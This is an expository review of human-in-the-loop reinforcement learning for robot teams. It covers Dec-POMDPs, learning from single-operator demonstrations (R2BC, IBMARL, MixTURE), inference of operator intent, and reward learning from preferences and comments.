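# Human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning for robot teams: how a team learns from its operator and infers what the operator wants

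## One operator, several robots, and what intent means

In human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning, robots learn partly by trial and error and partly from a person. The person may demonstrate the task, take over the controls, comment on what the robots did, or pick the better of two attempts. Most of this research pairs one person with one robot. A harder case is a robot team, in which several robots share a task and affect one another's work while a single operator teaches, supervises or directs them. Mattson (2026), in *Multi-Robot Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that researchers have yet to fully extend learning from demonstrations, corrections and preferences to such teams. Likely uses include search and rescue, disaster response, surveillance and warehouse work.

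In an invented example, one operator directs three robots searching for a missing person in three possible areas, A, B and C. The operator knows which area matters today, but the robots don't, and the operator is too busy to tell them. The routes to A and C start out the same and divide later, while the route to B is separate from the start. If the operator steers one robot along the shared stretch, the other two have good reason to drop B but no reason yet to prefer A to C. Researchers use similar settings. For example, Prem Maben, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intent-Aware Human-Robot Teaming*, built a search-and-rescue platform for studying how operators of mixed robot teams behave and for inferring what they intend.

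### Policies, rewards and copying a person

A policy is the rule that maps what a robot observes to what it does. In current systems it is usually a neural network with adjustable parameters, written θ. A reward is a number that the learning algorithm receives after each step, and reinforcement learning adjusts θ to increase the total reward over a run, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. Many algorithms also learn a value function Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. In Q-learning, the best-known of them, a robot takes action a, receives reward r and arrives in situation s′, and the algorithm moves Q(s, a) a small step towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the next actions a′. Actor-critic methods use one network, the critic, to estimate values, and use those estimates to improve a separate policy network,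 the actor.

Two common reasons to involve a human operator are that rewards can be rare and that they can be hard to define. In the search mission, the team gets no reward until a robot finds the missing person, and robots moving at random may never do so. A team that maximises a badly defined reward will miss what its operator wanted.

The simplest way to learn from a person is behaviour cloning. The person drives the robot, the system records pairs of observation o and action a, and supervised learning fits the policy π to them, typically by minimising the sum of squared differences ‖π(o) − a‖². This needs no reward. Its known weakness is compounding error. Small errors in the copy carry the robot into states the person never visited, where the recordings offer no guidance and further errors follow, as *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes in its review of imitation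 learning. If a cloned policy has a one per cent chance at each step of straying from familiar states, the chance that it strays at least once in 100 steps is about 63 per cent. For three such robots straying independently, the chance that at least one strays is about 95 per cent, and in a team one stray robot also changes what the others face. The usual remedy is to collect more human data in the states that the learner itself reaches. Even then, pure copying rarely makes the robot more skilled than the person it copies.

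### The standard model of a cooperating team

Researchers usually describe a robot team as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard definition. Its parts are:

- a set of n robots;
- a set of states, where a state s is the full true situation, which no robot need see whole;
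- a set of actions for each robot, so that one action from every robot makes up a joint action **a** = (a₁, …, aₙ);
- a transition function, the probability that joint action **a** moves the world from s to s′;
- a set of private observations for each robot, with the probability of each combination of observations after a joint action;
- one reward function R(s, **a**), whose value the whole team shares;
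- a horizon H, the number of steps in a run, or a discount factor γ.

At every step, all the robots act at once, each on its own information. The state of the world changes, each robot gets a private observation, and the team gets one reward. In the search mission, the state includes the positions of the robots and the missing person, an observation might be one robot's camera image, and the reward might be one point when any team member finds the person.

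No robot sees the state, so each robot's policy πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) depends on its history hᵢ, the record of its own past actions and observations. For example, a robot that saw a teammate turn off at a fork and then lost sight of it needs that memory to know where the teammate went. Amato warns that policies that react only to the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies with memory. The joint policy is the product of the individual ones, π(**a** | **h**) = π₁(a₁ | h₁) × … × πₙ(aₙ | hₙ), because no robot knows what the others are about to choose.

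This realism makes the problem much harder to solve. In a toy version, each robot has five moves, two possible observations and three steps to act. One robot can meet 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 observation histories, so it has 5⁷ = 78,125 possible deterministic policies. Three robots together have 5²¹ joint policies, about 480 trillion. Solving a finite Dec-POMDP optimally is NEXP-complete, which in practice means that the computation grows doubly exponentially in the worst case. According to Amato, no known learning algorithm is guaranteed to reach the best joint policy under partial observation. Working methods find good policies that are not necessarily optimal.

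A central computer could choose every robot's action, but it would need fast, reliable contact with all of them for the whole mission. Robots could also learn entirely alone, but they would miss the information about one another that a simulator could provide. The most common arrangement is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, usually in simulation, the algorithm has access to every robot's history and action, and sometimes to the true state. A typical design trains a central critic Q(**h**, **a**) on this joint information and uses its estimates to improve n separate actors, each of which receives only its own history hᵢ. Engineers then discard the critic and deploy the actors. *Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Mattson and Brown, 2026) uses this arrangement, so after training each robot runs its own policy with no critic and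 no communication. Amato traces the idea to planning research on Dec-POMDPs and, before that, to the theory of team decisions in the 1950s.

Central information does not always help. Amato points out that, under mild assumptions, actor-critic methods with a central critic are equivalent in theory to decentralised ones. In experiments, the methods with a central critic often do about as well and sometimes worse. The split between training and execution also affects how far an operator's input travels. A comment made during training can reach the whole team through the central algorithm, but a gesture made during the mission reaches only the robots that observe it, unless someone has built a channel to pass it on.

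### Why a team is harder to teach

The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of robots. If each robot has five moves, three robots have 125 joint actions at every step and ten robots have nearly 9.8 million. An operator who demonstrates a task to the whole team must in effect choose one of these at each step, and a team that explores at random has to find the right combinations by chance.

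Teammates also keep changing. Suppose robot 1 learns by Q-learning and treats the other two robots as part of the environment. Its best move depends on what they do, and they are learning too, so the problem it is solving keeps changing (non-stationarity) and its estimates may never settle. Human advice can become outdated for the same reason. A correction that sends robot 1 to the north door because robot 2 always takes the south one becomes bad advice once robot 2 has learned to go north. Even fully trained robots can fail to coordinate when two plans are equally good. If "1 north, 2 south" and "1 south, 2 north" are tied, each robot's own value estimates rate both doors the same, so both robots may choose the same door.

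It is also hard to work out which robot's actions earned a result or a piece of feedback, a problem called credit assignment. If robot 3 finds the missing person after robot 2 has cleared a path and robot 1 has wandered in circles, all three receive the same shared reward, and naive learning reinforces the wandering along with the rest. *COSAC* (2026), which concerns teams whose members act in a fixed order, describes the problem as underdetermined because a single team reward does not determine each robot's share. A common approach is a counterfactual comparison, which holds the other robots' actions fixed, replaces only robot i's action with an alternative, and credits robot i with the difference in estimated value, Q(**h**, **a**) − Q(**h**, **a** with aᵢ replaced). This credit is only as accurate as the value estimates. When an operator watching the team says "good", it is similarly unclear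 which robots' actions earned the praise, and also which moment it was for.

The operator's own capacity is also limited. Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues (2025) assume in *R2BC* that one person cannot steer even two robots well at once, because the load of monitoring grows with each robot and ordinary controls do not cover all the movements of a complex system. Their method therefore has the person control one robot at a time. Giving commands to robots that can already act on their own is easier than steering them. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), an account of a military swarm system, cites earlier work in which one operator could command eight to twelve robots at once. The operator's effort still grows in proportion to the number of robots if they work independently, and it grows more slowly only when one command can direct several of them. With dozens of robots, some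 researchers regard the mental load of conveying intent as the main bottleneck, according to *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* (2025).

These limits do not all apply to every group of robots. Hoque and colleagues define a fleet as a set of independent robots that run the same policy in parallel, such as robot taxis in different streets or arms at different packing stations. The probability of what happens to a fleet is the product of the probabilities for each robot, and the total reward is the sum of the robots' separate rewards. Neither is generally true of a team, because the robots can block, push or help one another and they share a joint reward. A fleet therefore has no problem of assigning credit between robots, and a correction given to one arm can improve the shared policy for every arm. Human attention is the scarce resource in a fleet, and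 results from fleets are useful evidence about how to ration it, but they are weak evidence about how to teach cooperation.

### Goal, priorities and limits

An operator who cannot dictate every movement has to convey something more general. Holder's (2017) US Army Research Laboratory report, *Defining “Soldier Intent” in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context*, applies the military practice of commander's intent to robots. Commander's intent is a short statement in mission orders that sets out the mission's purpose, the key tasks and the conditions that count as success. Subordinates use it to adapt when the plan breaks down. In Holder's working definition, intent is what the human wants the robot to do. In some circumstances the term also covers the robot's ability to infer the human's purpose and choose actions that fit it.

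It helps to separate the operator's intent into a goal, priorities and limits. The goal is the result the operator wants now, such as a search of area C. Priorities determine which aims matter more when they conflict, such as speed or thoroughness in a search. Limits rule out some ways of reaching the goal, such as entering an unstable building. A team can have the right goal and still fail its operator by getting the priorities or limits wrong. In reinforcement learning, the goal selects the reward function, priorities are the weights w₁, w₂, … in a reward of the form w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, and limits are constraints that forbid some states or actions regardless of their reward.

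A statement of intent that names only the preferred plan is of little use once that plan becomes impossible. Military evidence suggests that priorities should be explicit. Holder reports a 2007 experiment in which Winner and colleagues compared intent statements that prescribed particular courses of action with statements that listed priorities, such as risk and cost, for choosing between them. Explicit priorities led to better shared interpretation and better adaptation.

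Holder also describes a field test by Shattuck in which battalion commanders wrote orders containing their intent and their company commanders planned from those orders. Each company commander then responded to two situation reports, one in which events had blocked the assigned mission and one in which the company had finished early. The battalion commanders judged whether the responses fitted what they had meant. Of 32 responses, 17 (53 per cent) did, but 6 of those were weak matches, so only 11 (34 per cent of all responses) matched well. How long the officers had worked together made no significant difference, and some pairs disagreed about what a word like "delay" meant. The sample is small, and the battalion commanders were judging responses to their own intent statements. Still, the company commanders had training, a common doctrine and a written statement of intent, which is much more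 than a robot has when it must infer intent from a few steering movements.

People fill many such gaps with unstated background knowledge. Holder expected robots to make little use of such knowledge in the near term, so more would have to be made explicit, and warned that this could require so much preparation from the operator that the robots would no longer be worth having. Inferring intent from what the operator does anyway is attractive because it could reduce that preparation. Some instructions don't require inference, though. "Go to Waypoint 1 and watch" leaves a robot little to work out except its path. Holder considers the real test of intent to be tasks such as searching the buildings in an area for threats, where the robot must decide for itself how to carry out the assignment.

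### Changing the policy, or steering a fixed one

The Dec-POMDP doesn't represent the operator, and its reward function R is given, so the designers have to decide where to represent the operator's intent. They have two main choices.

One way the operator can influence the robots is to change their policy in training. The algorithm uses the operator's demonstrations, corrections, comments and preferences as data to update θ, and the robots behave differently from then on. This suits wishes that hold across missions. If the three search robots keep crowding into the same street, the operator can correct them over many practice runs until they spread out without correction. This training takes time and data, and a mistaken lesson stays in the policy until further training removes it.

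The other is to leave θ unchanged and give the policy an extra input, an estimate z of the current intent, so that each robot acts on πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ, z). This suits wishes that change from one hour to the next, such as which area to search, because the team doesn't have to be retrained for each change. The estimate may come from an explicit command, or the robots may infer it from the operator's behaviour and represent it as a set of probabilities over possible goals. *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* describes how some shared-control systems blend a person's commands with automatic control in proportion to how certain the inferred intent is. A fixed policy can respond sensibly only to the kinds of intent that its training covered, and a wrong estimate immediately leads to wrong actions.

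Hoque and colleagues make a related distinction between takeovers that improve the policy and those that only get a robot through a difficulty while the policy stays fixed. Under continual learning, the same takeover does both, because it helps the robot immediately and becomes training data. In the search mission, a single steering correction can also serve two purposes. When the operator steers a robot onto the road that leads to both A and C, the recording is a good example of how to drive that road. It is also evidence about today's goal, making B less likely without changing the relative odds of A and C.

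## Teaching a team by controlling one robot at a time

Most imitation learning for teams assumes joint demonstrations, which are recordings of every robot acting well at the same time. These usually come from one trained person per robot, a central planner, or a policy that already solves the task. Kraus and Kuckling (2026), in *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms*, point out that using an existing policy is circular, because a team that already has a good policy does not need to imitate one. A single operator can instead record one robot doing its part while the others do something else. How much the team learns from this recording depends a good deal on what the other robots are doing.

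### Short takeovers in a scripted team

*Enabling Multi-Robot Collaboration from Single-Human Guidance* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a game of hide-and-seek. A team of up to four seekers has two minutes to catch the hiders, who also number up to four, in a simulated arena 50 metres square with five obstacles. The hiders move at 8 metres per second and the seekers at 5, so simply chasing them seldom works, and the seekers have to cut off escape routes together. Each seeker receives a partial overhead map showing the surroundings it has seen so far, its teammates' positions and any hider within range.

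Training starts without a person. A scripted rule sends each seeker after the nearest hider it can see, and the system records 800 games in each of ten line-ups. Supervised learning then fits a neural network to these recordings, which show chasing but no deliberate cooperation.

Next, one person plays ten games in each line-up, about 40 minutes in all. The person watches the whole team, takes over a seeker when it seems worthwhile, and clicks where it should go. The other seekers keep following the script. The person can switch to another seeker at any time, or leave the team alone.

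The last step is fine-tuning. The network has an encoder, which turns the map into a list of numerical features, and a small head, which turns those features into the seeker's next position. Fine-tuning freezes the encoder and adjusts only the head, because 40 minutes of data is too little to retrain the whole network without overfitting. Each training batch is half human-controlled play and half scripted play, so that the policy keeps its ordinary chasing skills. All the seekers share one policy, so taking over one seeker can improve them all.

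The result depended heavily on what the encoder had learned before the person took part. With three seekers against three hiders, the script caught all the hiders in 36.4 per cent of games. A network trained to copy the script's next move won 12.0 per cent. A long-horizon version, trained to predict where the seeker would be five steps later, won 66.4 per cent, apparently because looking further ahead leads a seeker towards where a hider is going. Fine-tuning this version on the human data left it at 66.0 per cent. Another version, whose encoder first learned to predict the whole team's moves from one seeker's map, won 86.0 per cent after fine-tuning on the same human data. Each figure comes from 450 simulated games.

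The script ignores teammates, so an encoder trained only to predict one scripted seeker's path gains little from keeping information about them. Once the encoder is frozen, the head cannot recover the information it leaves out. If the person sends a seeker round the far side of a wall because a teammate already covers the near side, the head receives the unusual move without the information about the teammate that explains it. Ji and colleagues give much the same explanation. To check it, they erased the teammates' positions from the maps of two-seeker teams in which one seeker followed the script. This made no difference when the other seeker used long-horizon imitation. When it used the teammate-predicting policy, success fell from 78.7 to 66 per cent against one hider, and from 56.4 to 48.2 per cent against two.

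Both fine-tuned policies had the same human data and differed in their encoders, so the 20-point gap between them does not measure the value of the person's 40 minutes of guidance. Ji and colleagues report no score for the teammate-predicting policy before fine-tuning. Their better evidence comes from the two-seeker games, where they varied the amount of guidance. Against one hider, success was 22 per cent higher than with long-horizon imitation after ten minutes of guidance and 43 per cent higher after forty. Against two hiders, it was 29 per cent higher after ten minutes and 60 per cent higher after forty.

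They also built the game with small wheeled robots in an arena 5 metres square, where an overhead camera and a motion-capture system supplied the partial maps. They used a separate 45 minutes of human guidance and ran 20 test games per condition. With three robots on each side, the script won 11 games, long-horizon imitation won 9, and teams that mixed long-horizon and teammate-predicting robots won 16. No team made up entirely of teammate-predicting robots played on hardware, so these games don't directly test the 86.0 per cent result. With two seekers, the mixed teams won just one more game than the script, both against one hider (12 to 11) and against two (11 to 10). Even for 16 wins against 11, Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.18. The hardware results are in the same direction as the simulation results, but there were too few games to confirm them.

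### Taking turns

Hide-and-seek has a simple script that can run the other robots while the person controls one. Many team tasks have no such script. Round-Robin Behavior Cloning, or R2BC, the method of Mattson and colleagues, starts from untrained policies instead and lets the operator build up the team by turns:

1. The task resets, and the operator controls robot i for a whole episode.
2. Every other robot j acts on its current policy πⱼ, however poor that still is.
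3. The system adds robot i's observations and the operator's actions, the pairs (oᵢ, aᵢ), to a data set Dᵢ that belongs to robot i alone.
4. The operator moves on to the next robot, and after the last one returns to the first.
5. After every k demonstrations, each robot retrains by behaviour cloning on its own data set.

In the search mission, robots 2 and 3 would wander at first while the operator drove robot 1. After a few rounds, they would roughly do their parts, and the operator could show robot 1 how to work with them. Separate policies allow the robots to take different roles, but a demonstration for one robot doesn't directly teach the others, so the operator's work grows with the size of the team.

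Mattson and colleagues tested R2BC on four simulated tasks. In Navigation, three robots reach separate goals without colliding. In Balance, three robots raise a beam with a package on it. In Buzz Wire, two robots rigidly linked to a ball steer it through a narrow corridor without touching the walls. In Transport, three robots push a package that is too heavy for one. A policy trained by reinforcement learning, not a person, gave the demonstrations.

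The main comparison was with joint behaviour cloning, in which the same expert controls every robot at once, near-optimally and in perfect synchrony. Averaged over ten training runs, R2BC matched or beat joint behaviour cloning on all four tasks, even though one would expect the expert's synchronised data to set the upper limit.

Some of that lead may come from giving each robot its own policy rather than from taking turns. The joint method trained a single central network to choose all the robots' actions. Training a separate network for each robot on the same joint demonstrations, with only local observations, clearly improved the results on Balance and Transport and left them about the same on the other two tasks.

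Mattson and colleagues attribute the remaining benefit to the imperfect teammates. A perfect joint demonstration of Balance shows a level beam rising smoothly, so a policy trained on it has no example of what to do when the beam tips. In R2BC, the half-trained teammates tip the beam during the demonstration and the demonstrator has to correct the tilt, so the recording includes the recovery.

This works much like DAgger, which collects expert corrections in the states the learner reaches, and DART, which adds noise to the expert's commands so the expert must keep correcting. Mattson and colleagues gave both methods an expert that controlled every robot at once, and R2BC performed about as well as either. All three also narrowed the gap between the policy's error on its training data and on test runs. But disturbance alone was not enough, as the results became unreliable when the teammates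 stood still or moved at random throughout instead of improving from round to round.

The hardware trial used three small wheeled robots. An overhead camera tracked them, and a central computer calculated the local observations for each policy. The authors gave the demonstrations themselves, in simulation, with 240 for each method on each task. For the joint method, the demonstrator had to work three joysticks on two game controllers, sometimes laid flat on a table, and often attended to only one or two robots at a time. The trial therefore compared two ways for one real person to teach three robots, a more practical comparison than the one in the simulations.

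In navigation, R2BC scored 3.25 times as high as joint cloning on average, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.0773). In block pushing it scored 5.9 times as high (p = 0.0126). The researchers then let a supervisor take over a stuck robot for three seconds, once or twice per run, without retraining the policy. With one intervention, R2BC scored 3.92 times as high as joint cloning in navigation, which was a significant difference (p = 0.0094), and 5.84 times as high in block pushing (p = 0.0107).

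Each average behind these ratios covers only five starting configurations, and the tests were one-tailed, so two-tailed p-values would be twice as large. The scores measure closeness to the goals over time and how far the block moved, so a ratio of 5.9 doesn't mean 5.9 times as many completed tasks. The demonstrators also knew which method they were teaching, and Mattson and colleagues leave studies with non-experts to future work.

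### Which teammates to demonstrate with

R2BC's data set keeps every demonstration, including those from early rounds, when the teammates were least skilled. If an operator swerved around a robot that later learned to keep out of the way, the swerve stays in the training data. It is therefore unclear whether moving teammates help or hurt on balance, though results were worse with them in a larger experiment on real robots.

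In *Learning Coordinated Visuomotor Box-Pushing from Solo Demonstrations* (Matsumoto, Kinjo and colleagues, 2026), teams of palm-sized robots pushed 28 blocks into a central hole. Each robot ran its own policy on a small onboard computer, using only its front camera and no communication. One practised operator drove a single robot to collect about an hour of data per policy. In one version of the data, nine other robots stood still in the arena. In another, they moved under a policy learned from the first version.

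Ten robots trained mainly on the static data cleared blocks faster than ten trained on the moving data (p = 0.027, with three runs per policy). Robots trained on the moving data often failed to avoid a neighbour, and one stuck robot then caused a traffic jam. Matsumoto and colleagues suspect that demonstrations among moving robots were too inconsistent to teach avoidance clearly. Tripling the data helped the moving-data policy only a little, and several rounds of R2BC-style retraining did not substantially change the outcome.

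Differences between the tasks explain at least some of the disagreement. When pushing blocks to a hole, each robot can work unaided and the main problem is staying out of one another's way, so a parked robot can serve as an obstacle to practise on. In Balance or Transport, a parked robot is useless because the demonstrator needs a teammate to lift or push with. Matsumoto and colleagues limit their conclusion to loosely coupled tasks like block pushing. Even there, the static data did not solve crowding. A policy trained among ten robots lost throughput when 20 worked together, and a run with 40 brought only slight further gains.

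In the first experiments, the operator could see the whole arena. Every policy tested did substantially better when the operator saw only the live picture from the robot's own camera, and the static data still gave the best results (p = 0.005). An operator with a full view reacts to things the robot cannot see, so the policy has to copy actions whose cause is missing from its observations. Ji and colleagues' frozen encoder had a similar effect because it also left the reason for the human's move out of the learner's input.

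Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robots that Collaborate* that a robot learning tightly coupled work needs a realistic partner. They taught two real two-armed mobile robots to handle shared objects such as a tablecloth and a painting, with a single operator and no communication between the robots. The operator first drives robot A while a human helper holds the other side of the object. Robot A then runs its learned policy without further updates, but with deliberate variations in speed and timing, while the operator drives robot B. Finally, both robots act on their own policies, and the operator briefly corrects robot A when coordination starts to fail.

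This sequence succeeded in 53 to 70 per cent of trials on four household tasks, with 30 trials per task. Robots taught separately, with the same 80 demonstrations each, succeeded in 23 to 50 per cent. The final corrections were important for learning to wait. When spreading a throw over a bed, the robots responded properly to a delayed partner in 68 per cent of cases with the corrections and 35 per cent without them. Thirty trials leave wide margins of error on any one task, but the methods ranked in the same order on all four. Qiu and colleagues note that the approach may not suit tasks in which both robots need correcting at the same moment.

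### Leaving part of the job to the robots

Some methods reduce the burden by having the operator demonstrate only part of the solution. In a firefighting team where some robots can see fires and others can only put them out, the robots need to exchange messages, so a demonstrator would ordinarily have to show both the movements and the messages. MixTURE, the method Seraj, Xiong and colleagues present in *Mixed-Initiative Multiagent Apprenticeship Learning for Human Training of Robot Teams* (2023), learns the messages, so the operator demonstrates only the movements, one robot at a time.

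MixTURE uses adversarial imitation, in which a discriminator network learns to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from the robots', and the robots receive a reward for behaviour that it classifies as the demonstrator's. The robots also learn what to transmit to nearby teammates, and an added training term keeps those messages consistent in similar situations. The deployed team therefore needs working communication, unlike teams using R2BC's decentralised policies.

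The MixTURE study has much broader human evidence than the other studies. Fifty-five participants played a simulated firefighting game both with and without having to demonstrate messages. When they didn't have to, they reported 44 per cent less workload and rated usability 46 per cent higher. MixTURE learned good team policies from this varied human data, while a standard method trained on demonstrated messages did not. In separate tests with a scripted demonstrator, MixTURE worked with teams of three, six and ten simulated robots. The reduction in workload is measured against having to demonstrate messages as well as actions, so it does not show that MixTURE is easier on people than R2BC. MixTURE also does not account for poor demonstrations.

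Kraus and Kuckling also free the operator from controlling each robot's movements. In their simulator, the operator gives brief commands to some or all of the robots, such as "stop", "come here" or "spread out", or places beacons that trigger a command when a robot enters them. The discriminator uses features of the whole group, such as its average speed and how tightly it clusters, while each robot's policy still acts only on local observations. The operator therefore demonstrates how the group should behave, and the learning algorithm has to find individual behaviour that produces it.

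Results were mixed for three robots on six simple missions. Learned policies matched the human demonstrations at standing still and beat them at moving at full speed. They failed at holding a set speed and at foraging, where the human-guided robots shuttled efficiently between two zones and the learned ones only wandered faster than before. Kraus and Kuckling conclude that the policies did about as well as the demonstrations on the other four missions, but their detailed results are less favourable. At gathering, policies learned from human demonstrations scored below those demonstrations, and at spreading out they improved only slightly on random starting policies. The operator gathered the robots quickly and then left them parked, and the policies mostly copied the parking. Features of the group are easy for one person to demonstrate, but they can leave out what the robots most need to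 learn. In tests on real robots, which covered every mission except foraging, the behaviours remained recognisable.

### Demonstrations as a head start for reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues developed Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (IBMARL) to help a team surpass its teacher's skill. It begins with an R2BC session, freezes the resulting imitation policies μᵢ, and trains a second set of policies πᵢ by reinforcement learning on a team reward that the designers supply.

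At each training step, every robot has two proposed actions, μᵢ(oᵢ) from imitation and πᵢ(oᵢ) from reinforcement learning, each with some random noise for exploration. Taking one proposal per robot gives 2^N joint actions for N robots. Three robots have eight, six of which mix imitation and reinforcement learning. Central critics estimate the value of each combination, and the algorithm then picks one at random, with higher-valued combinations more likely to be chosen.

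IBMARL also uses this selection to train the critics. The Q-learning target requires the best next action, which is hard to find when actions are continuous movement commands, so IBMARL compares only the 2^N candidates at the next step. The critics therefore learn the value of following whichever policy is better in each situation. The robots gain useful experience early because the imitation policies already succeed some of the time.

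Mixtures allow the team to improve one robot at a time. If robot 1's new policy is now better than its imitation policy, but the new policies for robots 2 and 3 are still poor, the team can use the new action for robot 1 and the imitation actions for the others. Some candidates also differ in only one robot's action, which gives the critics the counterfactual comparison needed for credit assignment.

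Because the deployed robots run without the critics, the policies πᵢ must become good enough to work alone, and ordinary training does not ensure this. It nudges each policy's current action in whatever direction raises the estimated value, and such small local steps may never reach a better imitation action some distance away. Zhang and colleagues add a gated imitation penalty. Averaged over the states in a batch, the policies minimise

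−Q(**o**, π(**o**)) + α Q̂ g(**o**) ‖π(**o**) − μ(**o**)‖²

where Q is the critics' estimate of the team's value, Q̂ is its average size in the batch, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The gate g is

g(**o**) = σ([Q(**o**, μ(**o**)) − Q(**o**, π(**o**))] / β)

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how sharply the gate switches. If the critics value the team's imitation action much more highly, g is close to 1 and the penalty pulls π towards μ. If the two are equal, g is 0.5. Once the new policies are clearly better, g approaches 0 and the pull disappears, separately for each situation.

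Zhang and colleagues tested IBMARL on the four R2BC tasks with synthetic demonstrators, mostly with rewards given only at or near the goal. They compared it with two methods that learned from the same demonstrations. One replays the demonstrations during training, and the other adds a cloning penalty that fades on a fixed schedule. The table shows how many simulated steps each approach needed to overtake the imitation policy, and the final scores. Higher scores are better, and scales differ between tasks.

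| Task | Steps, IBMARL | Steps, best rival | Imitation score | Demonstrator score | IBMARL score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation (3 robots) | 47,000 | 122,000 | −48.7 | −17.9 | −20.9 |
| Buzz Wire (2 robots) | 104,000 | 296,000 | −137.5 | −71.2 | −68.9 |
| Balance (3 robots) | 2.33 million | never | 0.287 | 0.372 | 0.423 |
| Transport (3 robots) | 2.63 million | never | 15.7 | 37.2 | 21.3 |

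On Balance, where the score is the success rate, a demonstrator that succeeded 37 per cent of the time produced a team that succeeded 42 per cent. On Transport, the team scored well below its demonstrator. Navigation was easy enough for the replay method to catch up and finish slightly ahead, with a score of −19.6.

The penalty and the mixtures mattered on different tasks. Without the penalty, the Buzz Wire robots scored −111.6 when acting alone, and the same policies scored −81.6 when the critics still chose between proposals. Without mixtures, the Transport score fell to 15.3, no better than imitation, but scores on the other three tasks hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the imitation policy on Transport was often right for some robots and wrong for others at the same moment, while on Balance it tended to be right or wrong for the whole team.

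In a repeat of the Buzz Wire experiment, a human operator, one of the paper's authors, drove one of the two simulated robots at a time with a gamepad. The operator gave 24 demonstrations, of which only 13 reached the goal. The resulting imitation policy scored −143.4, on a scale where −200 is the worst possible. IBMARL overtook it after an average of 123,000 steps, against 286,000 and 296,000 for the two other methods, and finished at −87.7, against −132.9 and −109.4. IBMARL had scored −68.9 with the synthetic demonstrator, so the human's less consistent driving did lower its score. The replay method's score fell much more, probably because that method learns from the flawed recordings, while IBMARL can ignore a copied action that the critics rate poorly. This is encouraging, but the result comes from one person and one task, and all the IBMARL results come from simulation.

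The method has so far handled only two or three robots, and the number of combinations doubles with each added robot. Ten robots would have 1,024 combinations at every step, and 20 would have more than a million. Zhang and colleagues propose choosing for one robot at a time, or scoring only a random sample of combinations.

R2BC learns what the operator wants only from demonstrations, whereas IBMARL defines the task with a reward and uses demonstrations only to help the team find good behaviour sooner. Suppose the search team's reward counts only finding the missing person, and the operator's demonstrations always avoid an unstable building. The imitation policies would learn to avoid the building too. But if the critics estimated that a route through it finds the person faster, the gate would close and the final policies could take that route. Training is only sure to preserve a limit the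 operator cares about if that limit is in the reward or a separate constraint.

Other methods rely even more on the reward because their demonstrations contain no teamwork. In *Beyond Joint Demonstrations* (2024), each robot learns from separate demonstrations and uses the team reward to learn coordination, such as when to make way for another robot at a door. *From Solo to Symphony* (2025) clones a policy from solo demonstrations, then uses cooperative reinforcement learning to adjust its actions for teamwork. These demonstrations are easier to collect than R2BC's because no teammates need to be present, but the robots can learn what the operator knows about teamwork only through the reward. Zhang and colleagues suggest learning that reward from a person's preferences, so that one operator could supply both the demonstrations and the definition of success, though they have not yet tested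 the combination.

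## Learning rewards from an operator's comments and preferences

An operator who cannot write down a reward, or drive the robots well enough to demonstrate a task, may still be able to tell a good run from a bad one. In preference learning, the operator watches two recordings and picks the better one. A neural network called the reward model learns a reward that would explain many such choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the robots on that reward. Developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT use the same approach, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. With a robot team, the approach runs into the credit assignment problem because the operator judges all the robots at once.

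### What a verdict on the team leaves open

Most methods assume that the operator chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. Let G(A) and G(B) be the returns of two runs, meaning the total reward in each. The probability that the operator prefers run A is

P(A ≻ B) = exp(G(A)) / [exp(G(A)) + exp(G(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[G(A) − G(B)]))

Training adjusts the reward model to make the operator's recorded choices as probable as possible, usually by minimising the sum of −log P over all of them, where P is the probability the model assigns to each choice. P depends only on the difference between the two runs' returns. Some versions multiply that difference by a rationality parameter, which is high for an operator who nearly always picks the better run and near zero for one who picks almost at random.

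Now take two robots whose individual returns add up to the team's return, and two possible explanations of the same choice:

| | Run A (robot 1, robot 2) | Run B (robot 1, robot 2) | Team returns | P(A ≻ B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First explanation | (5, 1) | (1, 3) | 6 and 4 | 0.88 |
| Second explanation | (2, 4) | (2, 2) | 6 and 4 | 0.88 |

Under the first explanation, robot 1 made run A better and robot 2 did worse in it. Under the second, robot 2 produced the whole improvement and robot 1 made no difference. The algorithm should reinforce different actions in the two cases, but the operator's choice is equally likely in both. Showing the operator the same two runs again would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.88.

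The problem would disappear with enough variety in the comparisons. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates the known result that if the evaluator sees everything and fits this model, unlimited comparisons of all possible runs determine every run's return up to a constant. That is enough to determine the best policy, even where it does not determine the reward at each step. A real operator will compare only a tiny fraction of the possible runs. Researchers have therefore tried asking for feedback on individual robots, and choosing recordings so that judgments of the team separate one robot's contribution from another's.

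### Turning comments into rewards

An operator can name a particular robot in a comment, but not by choosing between two recordings. *M3HF* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this in a simulated kitchen based on the game Overcooked, where three chefs must chop ingredients, combine them on a plate and deliver a salad. Each chef sees only the five-by-five square of cells around it. The team earns 200 points for a correct salad and 10 for chopping a vegetable, and loses a little for every step.

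Training pauses at most five times. At each pause, the system records some runs of the current policies, and a person watches them and writes a comment. A language model, GPT-4o, sorts the comment into instructions for particular chefs or for all of them. It then picks a reward template for each instruction and fills in the details. The templates reward getting close to something, performing a certain action, bringing an object into a certain state or saving time, and the model can combine them.

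One comment in the paper is that "the red chef needs to be responsible for getting the onion". The language model picks the distance template and produces a new reward for that chef alone:

R(s) = −‖position of red chef − position of onion‖

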